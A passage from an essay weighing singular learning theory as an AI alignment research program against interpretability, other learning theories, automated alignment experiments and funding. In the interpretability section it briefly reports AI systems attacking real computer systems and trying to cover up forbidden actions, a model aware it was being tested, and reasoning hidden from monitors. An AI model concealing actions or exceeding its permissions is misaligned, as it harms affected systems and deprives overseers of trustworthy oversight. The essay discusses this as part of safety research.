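With short timelines, the applied program has the higher expected value, and theory would need a 24% chance of success to match it. With long timelines, theory has the higher expected value unless its chance of success is only 5%. In the last row, automation has cut the time theory needs from six years to two, which gives theory the higher expected value even if superintelligence comes soon. If automation also made the applied program three times as fast, that program's benefit would rise to 0.55 and the two would be almost equal.

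The benefit is at least as uncertain as the timelines. In the 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet explained it using the alignment researcher Nate Soares's idea that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain much of the data, and a network may learn them deeply. The behaviour that developers add by fine-tuning may be shallower and break first when circumstances change. Murfet hoped that SLT would eventually measure which structures are deep enough to survive such a change. That would be very useful, but Murfet called this account a motivating story without much support, and the later experiments have not tested it directly.

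### A portfolio of bets

In June 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and two other leaders of Timaeus joined Geoffrey Irving and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Irving had been the institute's chief scientist and had earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations that nobody can test. It knows of no single approach that is highly likely to provide them, so it plans to pursue several bets, "all of which could fail". These include learning theory (including SLT), game theory, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones.

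In this plan, SLT might supply "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model most. Resolution looks to scalable oversight, not SLT, for the settings, meaning what behaviour to aim for. One scalable oversight method is debate, where two models argue and a judge rewards the winner. A proof that honesty is the best strategy would be useless if training never reached that strategy, and learning theory could help find out whether it does. Elliott and colleagues raise a related problem. Where alignment has theoretical guarantees, they assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy, but an agent may have a quite different policy earlier in training.

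The new plan requires less of SLT than Timaeus's original agenda did, but its success also depends on other research. If SLT had a 20% chance of finding the knobs and oversight research had an independent 20% chance of finding the settings, the chance of both succeeding would be only 4%. Resolution is more optimistic because it expects partial success in one area to fill gaps in another, so each has less to achieve.

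Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and at first hoped to raise $100–150 million. It has already exceeded that fundraising target. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder committed $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The grant process took six weeks. The grant shows that a major funder wants ambitious alignment theory, but it isn't a judgment on SLT specifically, since SLT is only part of what the money will pay for.

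### Can automation make theory fast enough?

Irving told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years. On that timeline, a six-year theory program looks like a poor investment, so the case for Resolution depends heavily on automating the research.

Irving argues that theory should be easier to automate than experimental work. AI systems do best when a computer can check their answers, as it can with proofs. Resolution's launch announcement cited rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and an AI disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Progress in automated mathematics since then has strengthened this part of the case. Resolution also plans to test theories by experiment, which gives it a second way to filter out false progress.

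Proof-checking is of limited help for SLT in particular, because a checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that a real network satisfies them. The main doubts about SLT are whether SGD behaves like Bayesian learning, whether networks see enough data for the asymptotic formulas to hold, and whether the samplers have converged. Mathematicians could prove much more about singular models without settling any of these questions for a frontier model. Resolution concedes that its proofs will concern toy settings and that experiments could always add confidence.

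Irving also said that fast progress is more likely when the mathematics is shallower. SLT relies on the resolution of singularities, which Murfet told Filan is "kind of hardcore" and hard to get intuition from. But Watanabe has already proved the central theorems, and most of the practical tools need only a sampler. Automation might therefore help most with the engineering, such as by running the many sampler checks that researchers now skip.

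Resolution doesn't claim that automation will work in time. It notes that mistakes in work guided by research taste can be very hard to catch, even if the AI systems doing the work are not scheming. If the research finds only obstacles, Resolution intends to publish them, because they could strengthen the case for slowing AI development. The table assigned no value to failed research, so it somewhat understates the value of theory.

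### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the closest alternative to SLT, and its two best-known teams have moved away from the goal that most resembles SLT's. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, with experimental feedback on its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

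Part of the reason is that models are getting harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

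Interpretability researchers can already help with such investigations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Sparse autoencoders also remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool. Goodfire reported in October 2025 that it had deployed probes based on them at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to detect personal information.

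SLT has no comparable results on deployed models. The largest networks its researchers have measured are open models with up to nine billion parameters. Its distinctive results are about how networks develop during training, such as the hidden training stages and specialising attention heads that Timaeus listed in a 2024 review. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet also used the LLC to choose data that changed which algorithm networks learned. Most interpretability methods describe a finished network but don't identify what data would have produced a different one.

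Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A theory that predicted which training would generalise would solve a current problem for Anthropic. SLT has not yet made such predictions for any language model's character.

The two teams' change of direction can count for or against SLT. They have better access to frontier models than almost anyone, and they decided that a full mechanistic account was too slow a route to safety. SLT is at an earlier stage, so the same reasoning applies to it more strongly. But if fewer people now work on fundamental understanding, each remaining researcher may add more. Which consideration matters more again depends on timelines.

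Some researchers still pursue the ambitious goal. Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, both by Bushnaq and colleagues. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simpler parts, in the hope that only a few of them matter for any one input. Sparse autoencoders split up the network's activity instead. Parameter decomposition therefore competes directly with SLT, since both start from the weights. A successful decomposition would yield parts that people can inspect one at a time, whereas a susceptibility shows how a component responds to the data but not its mechanism. A fair test would apply both methods to a network with a known circuit, such as the one Ji and colleagues found for closing brackets, and compare how much of the circuit each recovers with the same amount of computation.

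### Other theories of learning

SLT is also one of several attempts at a theory of deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would predict averages over a whole network, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas, and it draws on exactly solvable models and on limits such as infinite width. The mean-field calculations that Vaintrob prefers to singular ones belong to the same tradition.

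Research on infinitely wide networks has produced a method that engineers use, and SLT has no comparable practical success. The method helps developers choose the learning rate, which sets how large a step SGD takes. A poor choice can ruin an expensive training run. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so developers cannot copy it from a small model to a large one. Theorists worked out how the initial weights and learning rates should scale with width. Under their scheme, called μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

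The example also bears on the objection that real networks are far from SLT's limit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP is asymptotic and does not fully explain why the method works at realistic widths. A formula can therefore be useful well outside the conditions under which anyone has proved it. But researchers showed this for μP by testing it on real networks, and each of SLT's predictions needs to be tested the same way.

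Simon and colleagues regard SLT as pursuing the same goal as their own work with different tools, and they hope the two groups will share tools. They expect that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. SLT can contribute detail, since researchers can already use its susceptibilities to connect a single attention head with a particular kind of text.

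Researchers at Simplex have a smaller program based on computational mechanics, the study of what an ideal predictor must remember about the past. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. They used the theory to calculate what an ideal predictor would believe about the hidden state, and found the same geometric pattern in the networks' internal activity. This prediction about what a network represents is sharper than any SLT has produced for a transformer, but it requires knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody knows that process for human language.

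The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which aim to estimate a network's behaviour from its internals without running it on huge numbers of inputs. One goal is to estimate the probability of very rare outputs, and rare behaviour is a weak point for SLT's local learning coefficient (LLC). ARC's work also has a long way to go. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods on small transformers and found that searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the network's internal activity. SLT has been tried on larger models and more kinds of problem than ARC's methods, but it is weakest on rare behaviour, where ARC's work would matter most.

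### Plain experiments on training data

Developers can also try different training data and test the resulting models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then almost disappeared. When the researchers instead trained on cases resembling the test, the test score improved but the models did no better in separate audits. Both findings concern how training generalises, which SLT is supposed to explain, and the researchers reached them without using SLT.

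AI systems can now run alignment experiments themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. Their best methods reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help.

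Each of the AI researchers' training runs took about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. Measuring the susceptibilities for the patterned reward model took about 2,000 hours on newer B200 processors, enough time for about 4,000 of these runs. This comparison leaves out the cost of the AI researchers. If a developer can measure a failure, it is hard to do better than trying thousands of fixes.

The comparison changes when nobody can measure the failure. Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging and that the benchmarks quantify only common failures. Irving doubts that results from today's models will hold for systems beyond human supervision. He says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic about this when they worked together at OpenAI. Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist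 answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but nobody can yet check this for superintelligence.

SLT may explain why models generalise well from some data and not from other data. For language models, the next step after the bracket experiment would be to compare SLT's predictions with those of experienced researchers. Researchers could prepare several training sets that look equally good on the target benchmark, use SLT to predict which will do best in later audits, and then run the audits. If SLT's predictions were more accurate, the theory would offer something that trial and error does not.

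### People and money

The 2025 Shallow Review of technical AI safety gives rough staffing figures for many research programs. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the programs.

| Research area | Full-time staff | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning dynamics, including SLT | 10–50 | 14 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
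| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 |
| Structure of representations, including Simplex | 10–50 | 13 |
| Heuristic explanations, including ARC | 1–10 | 5 |

By this count, SLT was fairly neglected in 2025, though less so than heuristic explanations. The first row probably overstates the number of people working on SLT, because the review's entry, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, also lists studies of training that don't use it. The entry classifies the research as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems actively resist correction. It lists no critiques, although Skalse, Vaintrob and others had published theirs by then, so the review is little help in judging the chance of success.

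Because of the $160 million, a further donation to SLT would probably achieve less now than in 2023. Timaeus started with $142,000. If Resolution divided its base grant equally among the five research areas in its launch announcement, which it has not said it will do, learning theory would receive about $22 million. For comparison, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, an international fund created by the UK AI Security Institute.

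Experienced people may be scarcer than money. Resolution says this shortage limits how quickly the field can use its funding, and that Resolution's own hiring may make it worse for others. A mathematician who knows algebraic geometry may still contribute more to SLT than to another program, but someone who could equally well investigate incidents at a laboratory would give up more by joining SLT.

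### Could it make AI more capable?

A theory that explains how networks learn could also help people build more powerful ones. Murfet accepted this in a written reply and gave scaling laws as an example. As developers add computing power, a model's loss tends to fall as a power of the amount used, so a theory that improved the exponent slightly could make training far cheaper. In an invented example, if the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. If it is proportional to C^(−0.06), halving it takes only about 100,000 times as much.

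For Murfet, whether SLT research is worth the risk depends on whether AI progress needs better theory. If progress would stall without it, the research might do more harm than good. If existing methods are enough to reach human-level AI, the theory adds little to the danger and may be necessary for alignment. Murfet thought the second case more likely and concluded that "we have to take some risks". In the interview, Filan added that it also matters whether alignment needs theory. If both capabilities and alignment need it, or neither does, the answer depends on how much the research speeds up each.

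Murfet told Filan that progress in capabilities had required essentially no theory, and events since then mostly support this. Irving expects companies to keep improving their models mainly by collecting more and better data. The premise that alignment does need theory is less secure, because experiments without much theory have made a lot of progress on failures that developers can measure.

The same tools could serve safety or capabilities. A method that selects data to remove a bias could also select data to improve reasoning, and in the reward-model experiment one version also made the model slightly more accurate overall on RM-Bench. The compute needed to score the data currently discourages using the method for capabilities. More efficient samplers would make patterning more practical for both.

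The alternatives carry similar risks. Developers use μP to train large models more efficiently, and an AI system that can run alignment experiments can probably run capabilities experiments too. Nothing so far suggests that SLT is more dangerous than the alternatives in this respect, so the concern barely affects their ranking. It matters more when the options are close. In the second row of the invented table, theory leads by only 0.10 percentage points, and it would lose that lead if the research itself raised the risk of catastrophe by the same amount. Murfet acknowledged having no systematic way to estimate such effects, and said the trade-off would need to be reconsidered if AI progress stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.
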